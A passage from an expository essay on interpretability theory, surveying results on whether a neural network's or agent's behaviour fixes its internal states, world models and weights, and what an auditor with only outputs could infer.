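Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, distinguishes such cases when it is trained only to predict the next token. They generated data from a process with three hidden states and three tokens. An ideal observer's belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points that an observer can reach form a fractal. After training a transformer on the data, they recorded the 64 activations in its final layer for every input and fitted a linear map from these activations to the ideal beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal.

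To check whether a regression on 64 numbers was flexible enough to draw any picture, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle. With the unshuffled beliefs, the fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and used it to plot the other 80%.

A further test used a process that emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The predicted arrangement of these states appeared in all the layers taken together, but not in any single layer. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%.

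The network's internal states therefore differed in ways that its next output did not show. Its behaviour as a whole could still show these differences, since any two different belief states lead to different predictions after some continuation. If anything, the experiment favours reduction, because the researchers predicted the arrangement of the activations from the process the network had learned to predict.

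But a transformer can behave perfectly without representing beliefs about the hidden states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one that does the exclusive-or task perfectly this way, with weights that Rick Goldstein chose by hand. The linear form seems to come from ordinary training, and Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in trained recurrent networks. It is less clear what to expect of large language models, because the processes in the experiments had three to five hidden states. The beliefs needed for natural language would have more dimensions than a network's activations do, so the network would have to compress them. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their transformers used the belief representations found in them.

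### A behavioural test for states

The Myhill–Nerode construction also gives a way to test a model using only its outputs. A model that has learned the parity task must give the same outputs after the histories 1 and 0111 for every continuation, and different outputs after 1 and 11 for some continuation. A model that passes the first kind of check but fails the second has merged states it should keep separate.

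Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built such tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The true state is the taxi's current junction and its destination, so two routes to the same junction should allow the same continuations if the destination is the same. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn, which on an ordinary test would suggest that they had learned the street map. But on the new tests, models trained on efficient routes often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' outputs, it contained streets that don't exist. The models also performed badly when detours were forced on them.

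These results are a good reason not to judge a model's states by the accuracy of its next output. They do not count against defining states by behaviour, since the tests that exposed the problem were also behavioural. But the researchers could run those tests only because they had the true street map and knew which routes led to the same junction.

### World models recovered from an agent's choices

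A state is only part of a world model, which must also specify what happens after each action. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require such a model, because an agent can keep looking at the world itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks must contain one, in a particular sense of "contain".

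They define a world model as a set of estimates of transition probabilities. A transition probability is the chance P that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. The transition probabilities don't change over time, there are at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state.
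- A goal is a sequence of subgoals that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually, or several such sequences joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the length of its longest sequence.
- The agent's policy is a fixed function from the history and the goal to an action, with no randomness.
- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

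The last assumption requires competence but not rationality, and does not presuppose that the agent has beliefs.

To see how choices reveal probabilities, imagine a robot pulling a sticky drawer that opens with probability P on each pull. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then open the drawer at most k times in 25 pulls, or press a blue button and then open it more than k times in 25 pulls. The first press commits it to one option. When k is 0, blue is usually the better bet, and when k is 25, red is certain to succeed. The robot switches from blue to red somewhere in between, near the typical number of openings.

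Suppose that P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. When k is 11, the chance of at most 11 openings is 34.5% and the chance of more is 65.5%. The robot's chance of success must be at least 90% of the better figure, or about 59%, so it has to press blue. When k is 13, the percentages are reversed and it has to press red. When k is 12, the two outcomes are equally likely and it may press either. The smallest k at which it presses red is therefore 12 or 13, and dividing by 25 gives an estimate for P of 0.48 or 0.52. We get this estimate just by asking which button the robot would press first, without pulling the drawer or watching the robot pull it.

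The general theorem puts a limit on the error of the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each pull adds two subgoals, one for being at the drawer and pulling and one for the result, and the first button press adds one more, so twenty-five pulls make a goal of depth 51. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. The error in the example was 0.02. The limit is higher because it comes from a general inequality that must hold for every P, n and δ.

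The limit shrinks as the goals get longer, though slowly. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 in the same case would require a depth of about 5,560. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 must encode an accurate model if it meets this low standard on long enough goals, though the same guarantee requires nine times the depth needed for an agent with δ = 0.1. The theorem is less informative about rare events. If the drawer opened once in a hundred pulls, the limit at depth 51 would be 0.021, about twice the probability itself, so an agent could meet the standard without knowing that the drawer ever opens.

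Richens and colleagues also consider myopic agents, whose goals must all be achieved at the next step. They prove that even an optimal myopic agent's choices provide no information about any transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probability of those effects, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of that probability.

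They tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption for any useful δ. The average error still fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the formula.

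This is encouraging for the algorithm, but it does not support the claim that agents without an explicit model acquire one, because the agents in the experiment had a model from the start. They estimated transition probabilities from their training steps and planned with those estimates. The algorithm then recovered the estimates from the agents' choices. The remaining error seems to come largely from the agents' mistakes. For agents trained for 500 steps, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155.

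### What "contain" means in the theorem

The theorem shows that the policy determines a model, so anyone who knew how the agent would respond to every goal could calculate the transition probabilities. A version of Block's lookup machine that stored the right first action for every goal and history would satisfy the assumptions and therefore "contain a world model". In this sense, the phrase describes behaviour, and the recovered model is a logical construction out of that behaviour. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, and does not settle what the agent knows.

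They add that the model must be in the network's activations, because the policy is a function of those activations. This is true only if we consider the activations for many goals together. To estimate P for the drawer, we may have to ask 26 questions, one for each k from 0 to 25. To answer any one of them, the network only needs to choose red or blue. The theorem doesn't require P to be in its activations at that moment, where a probe could find it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, similarly notes that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt on causal models does not establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

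The algorithm also recovers the probabilities of the world, which may differ from those the agent believes. They are accurate because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds. An agent that understands its environment but plans badly would break this assumption, and the algorithm might then miss knowledge that a probe could detect. Richens and colleagues nevertheless suspect that intervention tests for world models risk circularity. They suggest replacing the assumption of success with the assumption that the agent acts almost optimally by the standard of its own model. The same algorithm then recovers that model, but the new assumption presupposes that the agent has one.

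Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a policy does worse than the required standard on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy meets the standard. Without a guarantee that the agent succeeds, an observer who fits a model to its choices alone could therefore adopt a false model in which a bad agent looks competent. To rule this out, the observer needs independent information about how the environment works.

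### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that derives a model from an agent's choices without assuming that the agent succeeds. He considered a person who can rank all possible gambles. If she would rather bet on rain than on a fair coin landing heads, for the same prize, she treats rain as more likely. We can narrow her probability of rain down to a single number by comparing rain with finer and finer combinations of coin tosses. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits her choices. Her utilities are also unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

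Savage's theorem is probably the closest anyone has come to constructing both beliefs and desires out of behaviour. Its weak point, as with Ann and Bob's umbrellas, is that different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same choices. Suppose someone is indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry. We would normally conclude that she gives rain a probability of 1/2, but she could instead give it a probability of 1/3 and value the prize twice as much on a wet day, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Savage obtained a unique answer by requiring the value of a prize to be the same in all circumstances. According to *Math for AI safety*, recovering a goal and a model together from behaviour is impossible even in principle without further assumptions, because many pairings fit the same behaviour.

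Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by supplying the goal themselves. They also object that Savage's theorem doesn't show whether an agent has learned how its environment works. Probabilities and utilities might be fitted even to a policy that picks actions at random. They add that current AI systems don't satisfy Savage's axioms, and that his theorem needs a complete ranking of the options, while a policy reveals only the top choice.

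The first objection is correct, but Savage was trying to answer a different question. He wanted the probabilities that a person acts on, whether or not they are true. These are more relevant than the true probabilities to someone judging what an agent believes, but they are harder to obtain because the agent's success no longer helps determine them.

### Randomness, partial views and memory

Several papers in 2026 relaxed the assumptions of Richens and colleagues. The least realistic assumption was that the agent meets a single standard on every goal up to a given depth. Lu and colleagues prove that any imperfect agent whose action depends only on the current state and the goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify transitions one at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on the transition being certified. In one comparison using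 goals of depth 100, their method guaranteed an error of at most 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier theorem.

In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops. Certifying a transition requires knowing its true probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance. An auditor can therefore use the method to confirm that the agent's choices fit a known part of the world, but not to learn about an unknown part.

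Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. This condition is needed because an agent that ignored the either-or question and pressed each button half the time would still achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices would be uninformative.

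Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most 12 openings in 25 pulls" covers almost 17 million sequences of results. Cifuentes needs goals with only two alternatives, such as one success or several failures in a row. If the drawer opens with probability 0.2, a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row (probability about 0.21) to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row (about 0.17). From these two choices alone, we can infer that P lies between 0.188 and 0.204.

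The theorem still holds if the agent cannot see its surroundings. Even a blind agent must choose the right button first, after which it can wander at random until it completes the sequence. But the goals have to refer to the environment's real states, so the agent may reach a goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, a completely blind agent can be optimal and know nothing about the world. The recovered model therefore depends partly on how we define the goals.

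*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a more useful treatment of agents that see only part of their environment. These agents bet on tests of the kind used in predictive state representations, and they need to do well only on average. Simple bets for or against an outcome are not enough to recover their predictions. In the coin example, agents that expect heads with probability 0.82 and 0.89 both bet on heads. Nayebi constructs two environments that have the same best bet on every possible test but different probabilities.

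We can recover the probabilities by letting the agent choose between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose we offer ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that expects heads with probability 0.82 prefers the coin to eight of the ten, which gives an estimate of 0.8. This is much like Savage's comparison of rain with coin tosses, except that Nayebi assumes the agent does well in the real environment, so the method recovers the true probabilities.

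Nayebi also proves that exact transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened after a different action. Suppose pulling and pushing each open a drawer half the time. Pushing might work in exactly the cases where pulling would, or only in those where pulling would fail. The transition probabilities are the same either way, so an agent could act perfectly without knowing which is true.

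Some of these results constrain an agent's internals more directly because they concern its memory. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. Suppose two buildings have identical lobbies, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that performs almost optimally in both must arrive in the lobby with different memories, since the view and the goal are the same. For a perfect agent, the memories from the two buildings cannot overlap. This extends the earlier argument about even and odd histories by adding a numerical allowance for mistakes.

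One bit of memory would be enough to choose the exit, so the memory need not contain a map of either building. Yamin and colleagues show that the transition probabilities can be decoded from the memory if it also supports accurate estimates of how well each action would serve a range of one-step goals. Good performance on the original goals does not guarantee that the memory supports these estimates, so this has to be assumed separately.

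Nayebi comes closest to a proof that behaviour determines internals. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets, and neither makes any distinction in memory that the bets don't require, then their memories are the same up to relabelling. The second condition serves the same purpose as "smallest" in the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Without it, one agent could resemble the two-state parity counter and the other the four-state one, and no bet on their reports would distinguish them.

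## Theorems on how far a network's outputs fix its weights and representations

Nayebi's theorem concerns the distinctions that an agent keeps in memory. Mathematicians have asked a more detailed question about ordinary neural networks: can we work out a network's weights from its exact outputs? If we can, behaviour determines everything inside the network, because the weights fix every activation on every input. "Behaviour" here means the whole input-output function or, for language models, the exact output probabilities.

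Each theorem answers this question up to its own list of harmless changes to the weights.

### Swapping and rescaling units

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units:

relu(2x − 2) + 5·relu(x − 3)

Swapping the two units changes nothing, and mathematicians call this a permutation. We can also halve the numbers that go into the first unit and double the weight on its output:

2·relu(x − 1) + 5·relu(x − 3)

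At x = 4, the first unit's activation falls from 6 to 3, but the unit still contributes 6 to the output, which stays at 11. This scaling works for any positive factor λ, because relu(λt) = λ·relu(t).

Any network with two hidden units and the same graph as this one is the same network up to permutation and positive scaling. The graph is flat up to x = 1, rises with a slope of 2 until x = 3 and has a slope of 7 after that. Each unit produces a kink where its input crosses zero, and the slope changes there by the size of the unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. So one unit switches at 1 with a product of 2, and the other switches at 3 with a product of 5. Both units must be active to the right of their kinks, because otherwise the graph would not be flat to the left of x = 1.

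According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), units that use the S-shaped function tanh allow a sign flip instead of scaling. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of such a unit leaves the network's output unchanged.

The early theorems were about networks with tanh activations. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that if such a network has one hidden layer and no smaller one computes the same function, the function determines the network's weights, up to reordering the hidden units and flipping the signs of their weights. In 1993 Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag proved a similar result for recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, in *For neural networks, function determines form*. In 1994 Charles Fefferman extended the idea to tanh networks with many layers. He showed that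 if the weights avoid certain coincidences, the outputs also determine the number of layers and the number of units in each.

These results make it look very plausible that a network's outputs fix its weights and representations, but they concern tanh networks, and tanh is unusually smooth. Because of that smoothness, the exact outputs of a tanh network on any small region of inputs fix its outputs everywhere. This is not true of ReLU networks, because a unit that switches on only outside the region has no effect on the outputs inside it.

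### Reading a ReLU network from its creases

The graph of a ReLU network with two inputs resembles a folded sheet of paper. Each unit in the first hidden layer makes a straight crease, while units in later layers can make bent ones. For example, the second-layer unit relu(relu(x) + y − 1) switches on where relu(x) + y reaches 1. Its crease follows the line y = 1 where x is negative and y = 1 − x where x is positive, bending at x = 0 because the first-layer unit relu(x) switches on there. The bend shows which of the two units is in the later layer. In 2020 David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this geometry to reconstruct networks from their outputs.

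Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that the outputs can determine the weights in networks of almost any shape. If there are at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer, there is an open set of weights that the function determines up to permutation and positive scaling. "Open" means that if a network is in the set, so are all networks with close enough weights. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, like those for exclusive-or, has nine weights and biases. Scaling makes two of them redundant, and the theorem implies that the other seven all affect the function.

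Earlier theorems were often weaker than they seemed. Rolnick and Kording's reconstruction is unique only among networks that meet the same geometric conditions, so a network that violates those conditions might still compute the same function. To rule this out, Grillo and Montúfar show that networks with special coincidences among their weights form a set of lower dimension, which is too small to reproduce all the functions in question.

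Grillo and Montúfar's theorem is still much weaker than a claim about all networks. The "most" in the title refers to network shapes, not weight settings. For each of these shapes, the theorem guarantees at least one region where the function fixes the weights, but that region could be tiny, and they list its size as an open question. The theorem also compares only networks of the same shape.

Some of the exceptions are networks with more units than they need. It would be natural to blame all exceptions on such waste, but Grillo and Montúfar construct open sets of networks that are not identifiable even though no network with the same layers and fewer units computes the same function. Suppose the previous layer produces h and k, which are never negative because they come out of a ReLU. The next layer contains these two units:

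p = relu(h + 2k + 1)

q = relu(2h + k + 1)

Suppose two ReLU units in the same layer have input sums, p and q, that are always positive. The ReLU leaves both sums unchanged, so the units make no creases in the network's function. We can replace p with p + 0.1q and adjust the next layer's weights to subtract the extra 0.1q, which leaves the function the same. Apart from rescaling, we can mix the pair in two independent ways, by adding a multiple of q to p or a multiple of p to q. The function therefore does not determine what either unit computes.

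### Equal functions with different information inside

Remixing p and q leaves the layer as a whole with the same information, so a linear probe could still read the same properties from it. Other pairs of networks differ more deeply. Here is one from Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*:

Network D: relu(x + y − 2) + relu(−x − 1) + relu(−y − 1) − 6

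Network E: relu(2 − x − y) + relu(x + 1) + relu(y + 1) − 10

Each unit in E is active exactly where the corresponding unit in D is not. Since relu(t) − relu(−t) = t, the output of D minus the output of E is:

(x + y − 2) + (−x − 1) + (−y − 1) + 4 = 0

The networks therefore agree on every possible input. Both output −6 throughout the triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3). Inside it, all of D's hidden units are at zero, so no probe could recover the input's position within the triangle. All of E's hidden units are active there, and subtracting 1 from the last two gives x and y exactly. So within the triangle, E's hidden layer records the input's position and D's does not, even though their outputs never differ.

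D and E are a counterexample to determination for networks of this shape, and a more serious one than the pair that computes 3·relu(x), because that pair had identical activations. But the counterexample relies on an exact cancellation. Ramakrishnan proves that networks whose function determines their weights up to the harmless changes are dense among ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so an arbitrarily small adjustment can turn any such network into one of them. For example, if we replace x with 1.001x in the first unit of both D and E, their outputs differ by 0.001x, and the function of the adjusted D determines its weights up to those changes.

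This does more to preserve the theorem than to help anyone who has to measure outputs. For x between −10 and 10, the adjusted networks' outputs differ by at most 0.01, so a tester whose measurements are accurate only to 0.01 could not distinguish them, even though E's hidden layer still records positions in most of the triangle and D's does not.

Networks with more layers have further freedom, which Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, describe completely for inputs between 0 and 1. Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values between 0 and 1, and its version of "x or y" is the smaller of 1 and x + y. As in ordinary logic, "x or (y or z)" is equivalent to "(x or y) or z". We can write the two sides as two networks:

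1 − relu(relu(1 − y − z) − relu(x))

1 − relu(relu(1 − x − y) − relu(z))

Two networks both output the smaller of 1 and x + y + z. One combines y and z in its first layer, so it has the same first-layer activations whether y alone or z alone is 1. The other combines x and y but passes z on separately, so its first-layer activations differ between those two cases.

Zhang and Bölcskei prove that, apart from degenerate cases, two ReLU networks compute the same function on these inputs exactly when a finite number of steps using the axioms of this logic can turn one into the other. Non-integer weights require extra axioms. The two networks can have different depths. For example, relu(1 − relu(1 − x)) has two hidden layers and always equals relu(x) − relu(x − 1), which has one. Behaviour here therefore determines a family of networks, whose members can represent different things.

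### Attention layers

In a transformer's attention layers, each head computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key. It compares two tokens by multiplying one's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves these sums, and so the network's outputs, unchanged. The same is true of any invertible linear transformation of the queries if the keys are transformed to cancel it.

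*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) cites a theorem that, outside a negligible set of weights, two attention layers compute the same function only if they differ by changes of this general kind. The theorem covers a single layer without positional encoding, which is the part of a transformer that tracks the order of tokens. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (January 2026) still described the question as open for deep stacks of non-linear attention layers. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (October 2026) studies deep attention but leaves open which internal observations or interventions would distinguish networks that compute the same function.

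### Output probabilities fix the last layer

For a language model's final layer, there is a much simpler theorem. The model turns an input x into a list of M activations f(x), called the embedding. It also has a fixed list of M numbers g(y) for every token y, called the unembedding. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get the token's score, f(x)·g(y). The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

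P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all tokens y′. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state the theorem for two models with the same M. If each token has the same probability under both models after every input, and one of the models satisfies a diversity condition, then there is a single invertible matrix A such that f(x) = A·f′(x) for every input x, where f′ is the other model's embedding.

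The diversity condition requires a model to use all M dimensions. We subtract the unembedding of a reference token y₀ from those of the other tokens. M of the resulting differences must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and so must the embeddings of M inputs. This is easy to satisfy when there are far more tokens than dimensions, as in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens.

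The proof uses log-odds, meaning the logarithm of one probability divided by another. When we divide two probabilities for the same input, the long sum cancels:

log P(y | x) − log P(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If two models have the same probabilities, the right-hand side is the same for both. Equating their left-hand sides for M suitable tokens gives M linear equations. The diversity condition lets us solve these for f(x), giving each entry of f(x) as a weighted sum of the entries of f′(x). The weights depend on the chosen tokens but not on x, so they form one matrix A for all inputs. If A were not invertible, the embeddings f(x) would not span all M dimensions, which the condition rules out.

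For example, suppose there are two embedding dimensions and three tokens, and that after some input "cat" has a probability of 0.5, while "dog" and "fish" have 0.25 each. The log-odds against "fish" are 0.69 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". If a model's unembedding differences are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", its embedding has to be (0.69, 0). If another model's differences are (2, 0) and (1, 1), its embedding has to be (0.35, −0.35). Doubling the first entry of the second embedding gives the first entry of the first embedding, and adding the second embedding's two entries gives the other. The same calculation works for every other input.

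This result is the strongest support for reduction among the theorems about networks. Up to a linear transformation, the last layer's embedding is a list of M log-odds, so we could define it as that list, much as Russell defined numbers as classes. If a linear probe can read something from the last layer of one model, a linear probe can also read it from the last layer of any other model with the same probabilities. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a similar result and uses it to choose which kinds of probe to apply. In *All or None*, a 2024 paper on next-token predictors, Marconato and colleagues study which linear properties all models with the same output distribution must share. Nielsen and colleagues report that a looser relation between the embeddings still holds without the diversity condition.

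But the theorem applies only to the last layer. It treats f as an arbitrary function, so it would hold for a machine that looked up f(x) in a table as well as for a transformer. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of the intermediate layers as an open problem.

### Nearly equal probabilities are not enough

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how far apart their probabilities are. It is the average of log(P/P′) over outputs drawn from the first model, and it is zero when the probabilities are equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have a KL divergence as close to zero as we like while no linear map comes close to relating their embeddings.

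Their proof rearranges the tokens. A small example is an image classifier with two-dimensional embeddings and four labels. Its unembeddings have length ρ and point north for "cat", east for "dog", south for "truck" and west for "ship". Each picture's embedding has length 1 and points in the direction of the correct label. To make a second classifier, we swap the unembeddings for "dog" and "truck" and move the embeddings of dog and truck pictures along with them.

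No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because linear maps send opposite points to opposite points, and cats and trucks are opposite each other in the first classifier but at right angles in the second. Yet for a picture of a cat, both classifiers give "cat" a score of ρ, its two neighbours 0 and the opposite label −ρ. With ρ = 10, the probability of "cat" is about 0.9999 in both. The KL divergence between their outputs is 0.13 when ρ is 3 and 0.00045 when ρ is 10, and it keeps shrinking as the arrows get longer, even though the embeddings don't move.

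Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of this kind. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related embeddings and 0 for unrelated ones, never exceeded 0.001.

The two classifiers differ only in the probabilities they give to unlikely answers. For a picture of a cat with ρ = 10, the first gives "dog" a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and "truck" about 1 in 485 million, and the second swaps the two. KL divergence gives these differences almost no weight because the answers are rare. But the log-odds of "dog" against "truck" are 10 in the first classifier and −10 in the second.

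Nielsen and colleagues therefore define the log-likelihood variance distance, which uses logarithms of probabilities. For each label, they rescale both models' log-probabilities and measure how much the gap between them varies across inputs. They then do the same with labels and inputs swapped. The distance is the largest result, apart from some terms with a tiny weight. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 0 means a perfect linear match.

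The bound is an improvement but hard to use. A dissimilarity of 1 means roughly no linear relation, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The theorem also requires several conditions, including a stronger version of diversity.

Nielsen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces such rearrangements by training image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one classifier, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. The two had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. Their log-likelihood variance distance was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to apply.

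This experiment is less striking than the theorem because the two classifiers' probabilities were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.13. The experiment shows that models can perform equally well and have different representations, but not that training produces such models with nearly identical probabilities. Two dimensions also leave very little room for ten classes, and real classifiers use many more dimensions.

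Larger networks may learn more similar representations. In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points on a plane, and kept those with accuracy above 90%. With both four and six classes, wider networks had closer probabilities, as measured by the new distance, and more similar representations. They also varied less between training runs. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) had already reported that embeddings come closer to a linear match as models and datasets grow.

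The difference between the two distances also matters in distillation, where developers train a small "student" model to copy a larger "teacher". Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) find in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that a student trained to minimise KL divergence can match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to copy the differences between the teacher's scores preserved these concepts better. If no probability is too close to zero, a small KL divergence limits how much the two models' scores can differ, but Nielsen and colleagues found this limit too loose to be useful in practice.

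### Linear networks and the choice of small weights

In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, the exact outputs barely constrain the hidden values, as their elephant example showed. With one hidden layer, such a network outputs W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Fixing the product W₂W₁ fixes the output for every possible input, but the hidden values W₁x can still be nearly anything from which W₂ can recover what the task needs.

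Requiring the weights to be as small as possible removes most of this freedom. A network with a single hidden unit can compute the function 4x with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 4, 2 and 2, or −2 and −2, among infinitely many other pairs. The sum of their squares is 17 for the first pair and 8, the lowest possible, for the other two. If we know that the network has the smallest weights for its function, only the sign of the hidden value remains unknown. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest weights fix the hidden values up to a rotation or reflection. The distances between the hidden values for different inputs are therefore the same in every such network.

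Minimising the size of the hidden values together with the outgoing weights also determines the representation up to rotations and reflections. But unless the inputs satisfy a special condition, the resulting pattern of distances is different. The representation therefore depends on which quantity is minimised, and we cannot infer that from the function alone.

Braun and colleagues considered three pressures that might lead a network to have small weights: performance on new data, resistance to noise in the inputs, and resistance to noise in the weights. Only the last selects a particular hidden representation, and that representation reflects the task. For the function 4x, input noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes an expected squared error of 0.16 whichever pair of weights we use. With noise of the same size in each weight instead, the expected squared error at x = 1 is about 0.17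 for the weights 1 and 4 and 0.08 for 2 and 2.

They could also draw elephants in the hidden activations of a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits. Every training image kept its predicted label, but the function the network computes may have changed. Other changes, such as adding units with no outgoing weight, preserved the function exactly and could still obscure the task's structure in the hidden layer. Most of the networks with such additions were less robust to noise in their weights than the original.

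Inferring similar functions from similar representations is also unsafe. Researchers often compare two networks by using linear regression to predict the hidden values of one from those of the other. In the linear networks, how well this prediction worked depended more on the kind of solution each network used than on whether the two computed the same function.

### Which assumptions an auditor could meet

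The theorems ask for different things, and fix different things in return:

| Result | Networks covered | Behaviour required | What the behaviour fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grillo and Montúfar | ReLU networks of known shape, at least two units wide, with weights in certain regions | Exact output for every real-valued input | All weights, up to permutation and positive scaling |
| Zhang and Bölcskei | Non-degenerate ReLU networks of any shape | Exact output for all inputs between 0 and 1 | A family of networks |
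| Linear identifiability | Softmax models with the same M that satisfy diversity | Exact probability of every token after every input | The last layer, up to an invertible linear map |
| Nielsen and colleagues, bound | The same, with further conditions | Log-probabilities that match very closely | The last layer, approximately |
| Braun and colleagues | Linear networks with one hidden layer and the smallest possible weights | Exact outputs on the training inputs | The hidden layer, up to rotation and reflection |

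An auditor may know a model's architecture, because developers sometimes publish it. But an auditor cannot test every real-valued input, and with a language model cannot even search for creases as Rolnick and Kording did, because users can submit only whole tokens, not inputs between them. Grillo and Montúfar list identifiability from a finite set of inputs as an open question.

The theorem about the last layer is easier to apply, because the equations in its proof hold for one input at a time, so an auditor doesn't need to know the rest of the function. An auditor who can see the probabilities of 769 suitable tokens can calculate the smallest GPT-2's embedding of any input they try, up to one unknown matrix that is the same for all inputs. But they need accurate probabilities for unlikely tokens, which many services don't provide. If a service rounded probabilities to four decimal places,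 the outputs of the two classifiers with ρ = 10 would look identical for every picture. Someone who could only sample the classifiers' answers would need tens of thousands of samples to expect one informative mistake.

The condition on small weights is different because no amount of output could confirm it. Weights of 1 and 4, for example, give the same outputs as weights of 2 and 2. An auditor could rely on the developer's account of the training method, if that method favours small weights, or could ask to see the weights, in which case they would no longer need a theorem to work out what is inside.

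## Experiments on networks that behave alike but compute differently

An auditor who has a network's weights still has to run experiments, because nobody can try every prompt. Researchers have worked out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism, meaning the rule that turns each state of the network into the next. Their theory also identifies claims that no number of trials can establish, including some about systems with identical outputs.

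### The cost of establishing a claim

Suppose an experimenter is testing the claim that two particular attention heads carry the answer to a task on more than 90% of prompts. In each trial, the experimenter changes something inside the network, runs it and records the result. He et al. consider rules for when to stop and assert the claim, and call such a rule a certificate if its probability of ever asserting a false claim is at most a small number α.

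The number of trials depends on how hard it is to distinguish the real mechanism from rivals that would make the claim false. For one kind of trial and one rival, the average evidence per trial is the KL divergence between P and P′, the probabilities of the possible results under the real mechanism and under the rival. The experimenter can mix several kinds of trial, and the best mixture gives the most evidence against whichever rival is hardest to rule out. The evidence per trial under this mixture is the information distance D*:

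D* = max over mixtures w of [min over rivals of Σ wₐ · KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ)]

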